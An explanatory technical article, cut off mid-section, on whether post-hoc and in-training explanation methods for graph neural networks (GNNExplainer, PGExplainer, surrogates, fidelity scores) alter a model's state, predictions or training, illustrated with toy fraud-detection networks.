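# Whether explaining a model changes it: post-hoc and in-training explanation of graph neural networks

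## What would count as an explanation procedure changing a model?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input, which is a set of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually some numbers describing each node. Researchers and companies use GNNs to predict the properties of drug molecules, recommend products and detect fraud. Like most neural networks, a GNN gives no reason for its predictions, and researchers have built many procedures that try to supply one. Some of these procedures examine a network after it has been trained, while others take part in the training.

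That difference matters to anyone who wants to explain a network already in use, because they need to know whether explaining it will change it. The answer depends on what "change" means. An explanation procedure could change at least three things, and detecting each one requires a different comparison.

### How a GNN flags an account

A bank that wants to spot fraudulent accounts can turn its payment records into a graph, as *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) does, by making each account a node and each transaction a directed edge from the sender to the receiver. In that paper's data, most sending accounts appear only once, while a smaller group of receiving accounts collects money from many senders. Each node also has features. According to *LMAE4Eth* (2025), fraud detectors for the Ethereum blockchain often start from simple ones, such as the total amount an account has moved and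 its numbers of incoming and outgoing transactions.

A GNN processes this input by message passing. Every node begins with its own features as its representation, which is just a list of numbers. In each layer the network gathers the representations of a node's neighbours, combines them with the node's own representation, and stores the result as the new one. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write the general rule as

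h_v(k) = COMBINE( h_v(k−1), AGGREGATE{ h_u(k−1) : u is a neighbour of v } )

where h_v(k) is the representation of node v after layer k. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most popular designs, a layer takes a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers, and typically sets any negative results to zero.

After one layer, an account's representation contains information about the accounts it has dealt with. After two layers, it also contains information about the accounts those accounts have dealt with. A final classifier turns the last representation into a probability of fraud. A two-layer GNN can therefore flag an account partly because of a payment between two other accounts, which is one reason its predictions are hard to explain by eye.

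The network's weights, written θ, are the learned numbers in all its layers and its classifier. Training sets them by minimising a task loss, which grows as the network's predictions depart from the known labels. Once training stops, the weights and architecture define a prediction function f_θ, which assigns an output to every possible input graph G, including untested ones.

Banks have a particular reason to want explanations. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that compliance rules require auditable decisions in fraud and money-laundering controls. This limits how freely a bank can deploy an opaque model.

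### Explaining after training, or during it

A post-hoc explainer is a procedure that explains an already trained model while holding its weights θ fixed. It takes the trained model and a graph, written E(f_θ, G), and returns an explanation, such as a short list of transactions, but no new value of θ. GNNExplainer, a widely used example, searches for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction. Some explainers need only the model's outputs, while others also read its weights or gradients, which doesn't alter the weights (a gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another one does). Many explainers also have adjustable numbers of their own, separate from θ, and run an optimiser on them, so a paper may speak of "training the explainer" even though the model stays the same.

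In-training explanation covers any method in which an explanation step or an explanation objective takes part in training the model. It comes in two main forms, which developers often combine. One of them adds a term to the loss:

minimise over θ: L_task + λ · L_expl

Here L_expl measures how far the model's explanations are from those the developer wants, and λ sets how much weight it gets. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses this form for image classifiers. *MEGAN* (2022) applies the same idea to a GNN, updating the weights with gradients computed from the prediction loss and the explanation loss together.

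A basic training step moves the weights by a small multiple of −(∇L_task + λ∇L_expl), where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. With λ above zero, the explanation term changes the resulting weights whenever its gradient is not zero. The two gradients may also conflict, and *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that this can push a model into a bad local optimum, a set of weights that small steps cannot improve although better ones exist elsewhere.

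The other form builds the explanation into the architecture, as classifier(extractor(G)). *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an extractor scores every edge, the network keeps the edges that pass a threshold or rank in the top k, and a classifier predicts from that subgraph alone. If the extractor drops a payment, the classifier never receives it. The training objectives that Azzolin and colleagues list for these self-explaining GNNs also contain λ-weighted penalties on the edge scores.

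Post-hoc and in-training explanation can use the same formula, but only in-training explanation feeds back into the model's weights. One old way to explain a prediction is to compute its gradient with respect to each input and treat large gradients as a sign of importance. When applied to a trained GNN, this method is a post-hoc explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues compute the same kind of gradient during training, and one of their objectives penalises the model when the gradient is large outside the object in the picture.

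Camburu (2020), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes joint training, in which the explanation generator influences the training of the predictor, from post-hoc methods, which "do not influence at all the predictions" of a model that is already trained and fixed. Camburu therefore advises developers to train the plain network and explain it afterwards if adding an explanation generator lowers accuracy too much. Adding one does not always lower accuracy. The thesis cites a sentiment-analysis model whose explanation module did not harm performance, and a question-answering model that performed better with supervision on its explanations.

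Surveys of GNNs draw the same boundary but use different names. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes post-hoc methods as taking a pre-trained model with fixed weights, and "self-interpretable" methods as training the extractor and the predictor together. Dai and colleagues call the second group "self-explainable". *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reserves "interpretability" for models designed to explain themselves and "explainability" for explainers applied after training.

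The agreement is real, but Camburu's distinction involves two different comparisons. The claim about joint training compares a model with the one that a different training process would have produced. The claim about post-hoc methods compares a single model before and after it is explained. This second claim is true almost by definition, since a procedure that holds the weights fixed cannot change them. But whether a given piece of software holds everything fixed is a factual question that a definition can't settle.

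### Three kinds of change

The most literal kind is a change of state, where something stored in the running model object differs after the procedure. The object stores more than weights. Many researchers write their GNNs in PyTorch, a software library whose documentation page *Modules* distinguishes parameters, which training adjusts, from buffers, which also affect the computation but are not learned by the optimiser. For example, batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the numbers passing through it, keeps a running mean and variance and updates them whenever data passes through in training mode. The object also has a flag that records whether it is in training or evaluation mode, and some layers compute differently depending on the flag. The PyTorch page includes a toy module with no weights that adds 1 to its input in training mode and returns the input unchanged in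 evaluation mode, so the same input gives 1.6614 in training mode and 0.6614 in evaluation mode.

A researcher can check whether the state has changed by copying everything in the object before the explainer runs and comparing the copy with the object afterwards, number by number. Comparing saved files is not enough. The usual saved form, which PyTorch calls a state dictionary, leaves out any buffer that the programmer has marked as non-persistent. It also leaves out the mode flag, as a reply in the forum thread *What exactly does the state_dict of a model contain?* explains. Two objects that give different outputs can therefore produce identical files.

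A bank will usually care more about a change of prediction, which occurs when the model returns a different output for the same input. Running the model on the same graphs before and after the procedure shows whether this has happened. The natural summary is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two predicted labels differ. However, labels don't show how far the probabilities moved. If the bank flags accounts at a probability of 0.5, a shift from 0.501 to 0.499 counts as a disagreement but a shift from 0.90 to 0.60 does not, so the probabilities are worth recording as well.

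The outputs must be compared on the same input because many explainers delete edges and run the model on what remains. Suppose an account scores 0.9 on the full graph and 0.3 after the explainer removes five of its transactions. The scores differ because f_θ was given two different graphs, and f_θ has not changed.

A procedure can change a model's state without changing any prediction, for instance by filling a cache that no later computation reads. If the state and input are both identical, the output should be too, apart from deliberate random draws and small numerical effects. Such numerical effects do occur in GNN software. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, repeatedly trained graph attention networks (GATs, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour) from the same random seed, and in some cases still got noticeably different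 models. They trace this to non-deterministic operations in PyTorch Geometric, a popular GNN library. A careful before-and-after test therefore runs the model on each graph twice before using the explainer, to measure how much the output varies on its own.

The remaining kind of change, which could be called a training effect, is a difference between the trained model and the one that the same training would have produced without the explanation step. Inspecting the trained model cannot reveal this difference, because the model to compare it with must be trained separately. Dembinsky and colleagues train an unguided baseline alongside models with a range of λ values, repeat the training with different random seeds, and report medians. Their models classify images rather than graphs, but the design applies directly to graph models.

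Repeating the training is essential because a GNN's predictions can change from one training run to the next. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained 50 copies of each GNN on each of seven standard datasets, changing only the random initial weights. Accuracy barely varied between copies, but individual predictions varied considerably more. On the citation network CiteSeer, pairs of GCNs, each about 69% accurate, disagreed on 7.3% of nodes on average, and pairs of GATs disagreed on 10.3%. On most of the other datasets, disagreement was roughly 2% to 4%. Up to a third of the wrongly classified nodes differed between runs.

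Suppose a bank trains one fraud model with an explanation term and one without, and the two disagree on 4% of accounts. That is little evidence that the term changed the model, because two models trained without it might disagree just as often. The bank would have better evidence if it trained several models of each kind and found more disagreement between the two groups than within them, or a consistent difference in some other measured behaviour.

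Nor does equal accuracy show that the explanation step did nothing. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, their disagreement rate d must satisfy

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ min(1, e₁ + e₂)

Two models that are each 95% accurate may agree on every input, or they may disagree on as many as 10% of inputs if they never err on the same one. The explanation module in the sentiment model that Camburu cites could therefore have changed many predictions, even though it did not hurt performance.

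The kinds of change that apply depend on the procedure. A post-hoc explainer runs after training is over, so only changes in state and prediction apply. When a developer trains a GNN from scratch with an explanation step, there is no earlier model to compare with, so only the training effect is meaningful. All three apply when a developer continues training a deployed model with an explanation term. The baseline for the training effect should then be the same model after the same amount of further training with λ = 0, rather than the original model, because further training would have changed the weights anyway.

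### When the predictions match but the reasons differ

A change in training can also affect a model without changing its predictions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on tabular and image data, varying the initial weights, the order of the training data or the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) one at a time. For pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input, they compared the features that four post-hoc explainers ranked as important. Models with similar accuracy could differ in these features, and on tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap among the top-ranked ones. The networks were not GNNs, and Apicella and colleagues note that such rankings do not establish how the models work internally.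 Still, two fraud models could have a disagreement rate of zero even if one flags an account because of the amounts it moves and the other because of who sends it money.

Detecting such a change requires accurate explanations of the model, and researchers use three terms for aspects of this accuracy. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model uses. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the explanation is kept and the rest of the input changes. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation is removed or altered and the rest of the input stays the same.

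Part of an input can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, even in a trivial case. Suppose a model flags any account with at least one payment from a known fraudster, and an account has received two such payments. Either payment is sufficient for the flag, but neither is necessary, because the other would remain if it were removed. Azzolin and colleagues use essentially this example, with a classifier that only checks whether a graph contains any edge, to prove that the smallest explanation that preserves a prediction can score zero on their measure of faithfulness.

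## Does querying a trained graph neural network alter its predictions?

An explainer that only queries a trained graph neural network does not alter the network's predictions. Each query runs the network on a graph, and the output depends only on that graph and the weights θ. If the explainer leaves θ unchanged, the network gives every graph the same prediction as before, however many queries the explainer makes.

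It is still reasonable to suspect that explaining a network changes it, because many explainers compute gradients through the network and run an optimiser for hundreds of steps, as training does. Whether the network changes depends on which numbers the programmer gives the optimiser to update.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a one-layer GNN that adds a node's own feature to those of its neighbours, multiplies the sum by 0.5 and subtracts 1. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the resulting score z into a probability. The network has just two weights, 0.5 and −1. Suppose it is a toy fraud detector, and the account in question has feature 1 and three neighbours with features 2, 3 and −1. To find out how much the neighbour with value 3 matters, an explainer can run the network four times:

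| Graph given to the network | Sum | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 1 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Neighbour with value 3 removed | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only that neighbour kept | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Full graph again | 5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Say the bank flags accounts above 0.7. The neighbour with value 3 is then sufficient for the flag, because the account stays above 0.7 without the other two. It is also necessary, because the account drops to 0.50 without it. The probability moved because the input changed, while the weights stayed at 0.5 and −1 throughout. (A real GNN may respond strangely to a graph that has lost most of its edges, but that makes the explanation harder to trust and does nothing to the network.)

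### What each family of explainer adjusts

The main families of post-hoc explainer all hold θ fixed, and they differ in what they take from the network and what, if anything, they optimise:

| Family | What it takes from the network | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Derivatives of the output | Nothing |
| Decomposition | Weights and intermediate results | Nothing |
| Learned masks | Outputs on masked graphs, with gradients | A mask for each prediction |
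| Trained explainer networks | Node representations, outputs and gradients | The weights of a second network |
| Surrogates | Outputs on many altered inputs | A simpler model |
| Generation | Outputs on constructed graphs | A graph, or a generator of graphs |

To take a gradient with respect to an edge, give the edge a weight m that equals 1 when the edge is present and 0 when it is gone. The score in the example becomes

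z = 0.5 × (1 + 2m₁ + 3m₂ − m₃) − 1

and its gradients with respect to the three edge weights are 1, 1.5 and −0.5. Computing them uses the network's weights without altering them. As Kakkad and colleagues point out, gradients measure sensitivity, which is not quite the same as importance. In the example, the gradient at the full graph suggests that removing the neighbour with value 3 would lower the probability by about 0.22, but the actual fall is 0.32.

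Decomposition methods divide the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a portion. Here the account gets 0.5, its neighbours get 1, 1.5 and −0.5, and the rest is the constant −1. CAM, a simple method of this kind, multiplies each node's final representation by the classifier's weights, so it works only on networks that average over all the nodes before classifying the graph. GNN-LRP is more elaborate and assigns portions to walks along several edges. These methods need to read θ but don't change it.

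Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour near one input. *PGM-Explainer* (2020) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities. It randomly perturbs the features of several nodes at once, records how the GNN's prediction changes, selects the most influential nodes and fits the Bayesian network to the records. GraphSVX does something similar with a weighted linear regression. In both methods, fitting sets the surrogate's parameters and uses the GNN only as a source of data.

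Generation methods such as XGNN and *GNNInterpreter* (2022) try to show what the network has learned as typical of a class. They adjust generated graphs, or the generator that produces them, until the GNN assigns the graphs strongly to the chosen class. The resulting graphs describe the network's general behaviour rather than any particular decision. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* that a graph generated by XGNN may not occur inside any real input.

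*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most GNN explainers look for the important part of a single input graph. Some search through candidate subgraphs directly. Others learn a mask, which is the approach that most resembles training.

### GNNExplainer step by step

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, begin with the part of the graph that can affect the prediction at all. For a node in an L-layer network, this is the neighbourhood within L steps, which they call the computation graph. Within it they look for a small subgraph S, together with the features of its nodes, that has the highest mutual information with the predicted label Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

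maximise over S: I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term, H(Y), is constant because the trained GNN's parameters, θ, are fixed, so the task reduces to minimising the second term, the uncertainty of the network's prediction when it receives only the subgraph. If the optimiser could also change θ, it could reduce this uncertainty by making the network's predictions more confident, and the result would no longer describe the network the bank had deployed.

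Trying every subgraph is hopeless, since a neighbourhood with 50 edges has more than 10¹⁵ of them. GNNExplainer therefore replaces the choice between keeping and removing an edge with a mask value between 0 and 1. It stores an unrestricted number M for each edge and uses m = σ(M) as the edge's weight. In the form that most implementations use, the loss is

L(M) = −log P_θ(y | A ⊙ m, X) + α · (sum of the mask values) + β · (mean of h(m) over the edges)

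A is the adjacency matrix, a table recording which nodes are connected, and ⊙ multiplies each of its entries by the matching mask value. The label y is the GNN's prediction on the full graph, so the first term favours masks that preserve that prediction. The second term penalises large explanations. In the third, h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each edge towards being clearly in or out of the explanation.

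The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the trained GNN on the full graph and record its predicted label y.
2. Give every edge a random M close to 0, so that its mask value starts near 0.5.
3. Run the GNN on the masked graph and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to M.
5. Move M a small step against that gradient: M ← M − η∇_M L, where η is the step size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then discard the edges with low mask values.

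Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 repetitions with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step but otherwise follows the same rule. They then thresholded each node's mask and kept the connected piece containing that node.

The weights θ do take part in step 4. By the chain rule, the gradient for one edge is

∂L/∂M = (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂m) × (∂m/∂M), plus the terms from the two penalties

and the middle factor depends on θ. But θ enters this calculation as a set of constants, and step 5 updates only M. The source code is equally explicit. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, the function that fits the explanation creates an empty list, adds the node mask and the edge mask to it, and passes the list to Adam. The GNN's weights are not on the list, so no optimiser step can move them. (Whether software can leave other traces in the model object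 is a separate matter.)

On the toy fraud detector, the procedure starts with all three edges at about 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. With PyTorch Geometric's default size penalty of α = 0.005, the gradients of the loss with respect to the three mask values are about −0.37, −0.56 and 0.19. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the edges to the neighbours with values 2 and 3 and weakens the edge to the neighbour with value −1. Repeated steps push the mask towards 1, 1 and 0, where the probability is 0.88. The explanation is "the neighbours with values 2 and 3". The model still gives 0.82 on the full graph, because the optimiser changes only the mask values and leaves the model's weights fixed.

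GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over node features in the same way. To remove a feature, Ying and colleagues blend its real value with one drawn at random from the data, and the mask controls the blend. Setting the feature to zero would be a poor way to remove it because zero may be a meaningful value, as it is for an account that has never received a payment.

### PGExplainer trains a second network

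GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction, which is slow for a bank with many flagged accounts. Luo and colleagues proposed PGExplainer to avoid this. It is a small neural network, with its own weights Ψ, that learns to score edges for a whole population of predictions. To explain the prediction at node v, it scores the edge between nodes i and j as

ω_ij = MLP_Ψ([z_i; z_j; z_v])

Here z_i, z_j and z_v are the final representations that the trained GNN computed for the three nodes, and the square brackets join them into one list. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a basic kind of neural network. The higher the score, the more likely the edge is to belong in the explanation.

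To train Ψ, PGExplainer turns the scores into randomly sampled edge weights:

ê_ij = σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ )

The number ε is a new random draw between 0 and 1, and τ, the temperature, controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. Writing the sample this way confines the randomness to ε, so the gradient can still reach ω and, through it, Ψ. The trained GNN then runs on the sampled graph, and the loss measures how much its prediction differs from the one it made on the full graph. Luo and colleagues' pseudocode for the whole algorithm uses the GNN's parameters to run the GNN but updates only Ψ.

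So PGExplainer does train a neural network, but not the one it explains. After training, it can score the edges around a new account in a single pass, whereas GNNExplainer has to run a new optimisation. Luo and colleagues report that this made PGExplainer up to 108 times faster. That figure excludes PGExplainer's training time but includes all of GNNExplainer's optimisation, so it is fair for a bank that explains thousands of accounts but overstates the speedup for one that explains ten. If the bank retrains its fraud model, it will also need to retrain Ψ, the shared network, because the representations Ψ takes as input will change.

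### How much of this is already in the gradients

GNNExplainer's hundreds of optimisation steps may reveal little more than a single gradient computation would. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a GNN with one linear layer, the subgraph that maximises GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective contains exactly the edges that push the score towards the predicted class. The toy fraud detector is a network of this kind, and the mask kept the two edges with positive gradients and dropped the one with a negative gradient.

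They also prove that, in deeper networks, if the gradient of the score with respect to an edge's weight is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, the best mask value for that edge is 1, and if it is always negative, the best value is 0. The proof covers binary classification and considers one edge at a time, although GNNExplainer optimises all the edges together.

To test how widely this holds, He, Rafiey and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with a crude rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. The average similarity was 0.998 for a one-layer network trained to tell whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and 0.85 for a four-layer network trained to predict a node's distance from an infected node. On real data, few edge gradients changed sign in node classification,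 so the proof's condition mostly held. In graph classification, almost all of them changed sign somewhere between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover those cases, though the two kinds of mask often remained similar.

Because of this behaviour, GNNExplainer's masks also fail to distinguish some neighbours that affect the score differently. In the toy example, the neighbours with values 2 and 3 both get masks near 1, although one contributes 50% more than the other. The size penalty would push the mask of a neighbour with value 0, which contributes nothing, to near 0, making it look the same as the neighbour with value −1, which lowers the score. He, Rafiey and colleagues remedy this by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target. The second mask picks out the evidence against the original prediction, and neither run changes the GNN.

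The analysis does not cover PGExplainer, and the paper lists explainers of that type as future work. But it does make GNNExplainer's optimiser much easier to understand, because much of what the mask learns is a set of signs that a single backward pass through the fixed network can supply.

### Rewriting the backward pass

Some explainers modify the backward pass, which computes gradients from output to input. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative gradients to zero during this pass, so that only evidence in favour of the output remains. In the toy network, this would change the edge gradients from 1, 1.5 and −0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 0. Predictions don't change, because they come from the forward pass, from input to output, which still gives a score of 1.5.

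Guided backpropagation does not alter the model, but it may explain the model poorly. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods of this kind, which propagate relevance backwards under modified rules, on image classifiers. For every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers, so changing those layers could change the predictions while leaving the explanation much the same. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still lists this insensitivity to randomised weights as a key challenge.

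Once someone uses an attribution to update the model's parameters θ, it is part of training and no longer just a query, regardless of the rules that produced it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) mentions a few works that use such attributions to improve models.

### Explaining a modified copy

A researcher can also leave the deployed network unchanged and explain a different one. Attention baselines are the mildest case. Reading a GAT's attention weights doesn't change the network, but a GCN has no such weights. To compare their methods with attention, Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each trained a separate attention network on the same data, so the attention weights described that network rather than the GNN the other methods were explaining.

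In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) deliberately modify a copy of the trained GNN. They worry that a GNN trained on ordinary graphs has never processed an edge with a weight of 0.3, so its gradients on masked graphs may be unreliable. Their method, STORE, uses an existing explainer to pick out the edges that seem important. It then builds new versions of the training graphs, with high random weights on those edges and low ones on the rest, and trains the copy on the original and reweighted graphs together. After up to about three rounds, the explainer explains the copy instead of the original GNN.

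The original model's weights and predictions do not change. But once the copy has been updated, the explanation describes a different function, and evidence is needed that it also holds for the original. Chen and colleagues prove that the two models share the same explanation almost surely if both come close to the lowest possible error rate and each input has a unique, stable explanation. They also report that, in their tests, the copy preserved the original's predictive behaviour and explanatory structures.

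The proof's conditions are strict, and least likely to hold for the models that most need explaining. If a fraud detector is accurate only because of a quirk in the data, a copy trained to respond to better evidence may stop relying on that quirk, in which case the copy's explanations won't reveal it. STORE's results include a possible example. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the original network often stayed accurate when the supposedly important edges were weak and the background edges were strong. Chen and colleagues suggest it may have been exploiting spurious background structure. After the extra training, the copy focused better on the important edges.

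The benefit also varies by explainer and dataset. Chen and colleagues scored explanations by how well they ranked the edges known to matter, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With PGExplainer on MUTAG, switching to the copy raised the score from 0.53 to 0.77. With GNNExplainer, the score rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, and on Benzene, another set of molecules, it fell from 0.604 to 0.595. An explanation can agree better with the known edges without better describing the original network, which may have used other edges.

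### When the explanation takes over the job

Surrogates and extracted rules raise a more practical problem, because they can make predictions themselves. After seeing the four queries on the toy network, an analyst at the bank might summarise it with the rule "flag the account if any neighbour has a value of 3 or more". The rule matches the network on all four queries and is easier to audit, so the bank might want to use it instead. But an account with feature 1 and two neighbours with value 2 has a sum of 5, the same as the original account. The network would flag it at 0.82, but the rule would not flag it.

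*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extracts such rules automatically. It first gives each node a code for the shape of its neighbourhood. A decision tree, which classifies things through a series of yes-or-no questions, then finds which numbers in the GNN's final representations best separate its predicted classes. The method combines the shape codes with those numbers to produce a list of properties that a graph may have, and a second tree learns which properties go with which prediction. Further trees translate the properties into statements about the input. In one small demonstration, the method reduced the whole GNN to a single rule, which assigns a graph to class 1 if any node has exactly two edges.

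The GNN only supplies representations and predictions during this process, so extracting the rules is still querying. Geng and colleagues tested the rules by measuring how often their predictions matched the GNN's on test data, weighted by class. Across eight datasets, the match ranged from about 60% on Twitch to 87% on Reddit, with 81% on a dataset of mutagenic molecules. The rival methods did worse, and the rules that GLGExplainer produced for the IMDB dataset never matched the GNN's predictions.

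Rules that match a complicated network's predictions 81% of the time may be a useful summary of it, but using them in its place would change roughly one prediction in five. Klabunde and Lemmerich's retrained GNNs disagreed on only about 2% to 10% of predictions. The datasets and tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that replacing a GNN with its extracted rules could change more decisions than retraining it from scratch. Some of the changes might be improvements, since the 81% measures only how often the rules agree with the GNN. The original GNN would still return its old predictions if anyone ran it, but the bank's customers would get their decisions from the rules.

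## Why does the model answer differently on the explainer's altered graphs?

The model answers differently because each altered graph is a new input to the same function, as in the toy fraud detector. Such differences are common. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested explanations on BA-Shapes, a synthetic network with small house-shaped groups of nodes attached to it. They trimmed each explanation to its most important edges and ran the unchanged GNN on what was left. The GNN predicted a different class for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. (The last figure is less surprising, since CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, and such edges need not preserve it on their own.)

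The model's different answers on altered graphs don't show that the model has changed, but they can still mislead. An explainer uses them to infer what the model does on the real graph. That inference can fail because the altered graph is unlike anything in the training data, or because a partial mask has added a signal that the real graph doesn't contain.

### Fid+ and Fid−

Researchers often grade explanations with the same kind of query. Let S be the explanation, G∖S the graph without the explanation's edges, and f(G)_y the probability that the model gives to class y. For a single graph, the two standard fidelity scores are

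Fid+ = f(G)_y − f(G∖S)_y

Fid− = f(G)_y − f(S)_y

and papers report their averages over many graphs. As *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains, a high Fid+ suggests that the explanation is necessary and a low Fid− that it is sufficient. For the neighbour with value 3 in the toy detector, Fid+ is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 and Fid− is 0.82 − 0.73 = 0.09. The names are not fully settled: Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, call Fid+ "sufficiency", so it is worth checking the formula before comparing papers.

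Both scores rely on the model's output for a fragment of a graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a GNN that is accurate on ordinary graphs may not give sensible outputs on fragments. In the MUTAG molecules, for example, the accepted explanation for a mutagenic compound can be a nitro group with only two edges, but the GNN was trained on whole molecules. A graph unlike those seen in training is called out-of-distribution.

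Graphs are especially prone to this problem because their structure is discrete. A researcher can adjust each pixel of an image slightly, but an edge is either present or absent. Removing one bond can break a carbon ring and leave a chemically invalid molecule.

### A drop caused only by the size of the graph

Suppose a bank trains a GNN on accounts that all have exactly 20 transactions. Fraudulent accounts contain a loop, in which the account sends money to someone and gets it back, and honest accounts do not. The trained network computes the score

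z = 4c + 0.3n − 8

where c is 1 if the loop is present and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of transactions. The sigmoid turns z into a probability of fraud, as before. An explainer correctly names the two payments in the loop, and the bank checks its answer:

| Graph given to the network | c | n | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.88 |
| An honest account | 0 | 20 | −2 | 0.12 |
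| The loop alone | 1 | 2 | −3.4 | 0.03 |
| The other 18 payments | 0 | 18 | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The probability of fraud falls from 0.88 to 0.03 when the network receives the loop alone, because the graph then has 2 transactions instead of 20. All the evidence of fraud is still there, yet the loop gets a very poor Fid− of 0.85 (lower is better). Both scores wrongly rank the 18 irrelevant payments above the loop. The payments have a slightly better Fid− of 0.81, and their Fid+ (higher is better) is 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the loop.

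A second network, with the score z = 4c − 2, gives the same output as the first for every account with 20 transactions, so the two differ only on graphs that weren't in the bank's training data. The loop alone is one such graph, and the second network gives it a probability of 0.88, for a perfect Fid− of zero.

The first network's bad score reflects how it really behaves. It would give 0.03 to an account with only those two payments, and a bank that opens new accounts would want to know that. But the score isn't evidence about accounts with 20 transactions.

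Similar failures occur in trained networks. On one MUTAG molecule, Zheng and colleagues compared the correct explanation with a deliberately wrong one that contained no information about the label. The correct explanation got a Fid− of 0.63 and the wrong one got −0.03, so the wrong one appeared far more sufficient. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, graded explainers with a closely related score and found that randomly chosen edges scored best on one synthetic dataset. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the best score went to the inverse of the correct explanation, which marked the unimportant edges as important. They also found that, in the GNN's internal representations, the explanatory fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones.

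Even so, most papers have not corrected for the problem. Proszewska and Siddharth list 19 earlier works on GNN explanation. Sixteen measured sufficiency, and 14 of those did not account for out-of-distribution graphs.

### Masks that add evidence

Weakening an edge with a partial mask can also create a signal that the real graph does not contain, a problem known as introduced evidence. Suppose a network has learned that payments just below a reporting limit of 10,000 are suspicious. An explainer gives a payment of 18,000 a mask value of 0.53, and the message along that edge is multiplied by this value. If the message is the amount, the network receives 9,540, and the fraud probability may rise because of a payment that is not in the real graph. If the predicted class is fraud, an explainer such as GNNExplainer, which searches for mask values that support the predicted class, may select 0.53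 because it raises that probability.

The explainer usually thresholds the mask before showing it, which produces yet another input. The optimiser scored a graph with many partially weighted edges, but the user sees a small graph whose edges all have full weight. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend checking that the final subgraph still gets the original label, and moving to the next best explanation if it does not. This check takes little compute and catches real failures, but it would also reject the correct explanation in the 20-transaction example.

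*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general effect of masks. Multiplying a message by a mask value removes some of its information and also shrinks it. If every edge in a layer has a mask value of 0.5, as in GNNExplainer's first step, the average squared size of that layer's messages falls to a quarter (0.5²) of its normal value. Later layers receive these unusually small messages and shrink them again. A change in the prediction may therefore come from the lost information, the smaller messages, or both.

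To check whether poor explanations were to blame, they built masks from the edges known to be correct. The GNN's representations still moved away from those of the original graphs. In both types of GNN they examined, the messages were already smaller in the first layer, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers.

### Removing only a little

One repair is to keep the altered graph close to the original. Zheng and colleagues replace the standard scores with versions that remove a small random part of the graph:

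robust Fid+ = average of f(G)_y − f(G minus a random fraction α₁ of S)_y

robust Fid− = average of f(G)_y − f(S plus a random fraction α₂ of the other edges)_y

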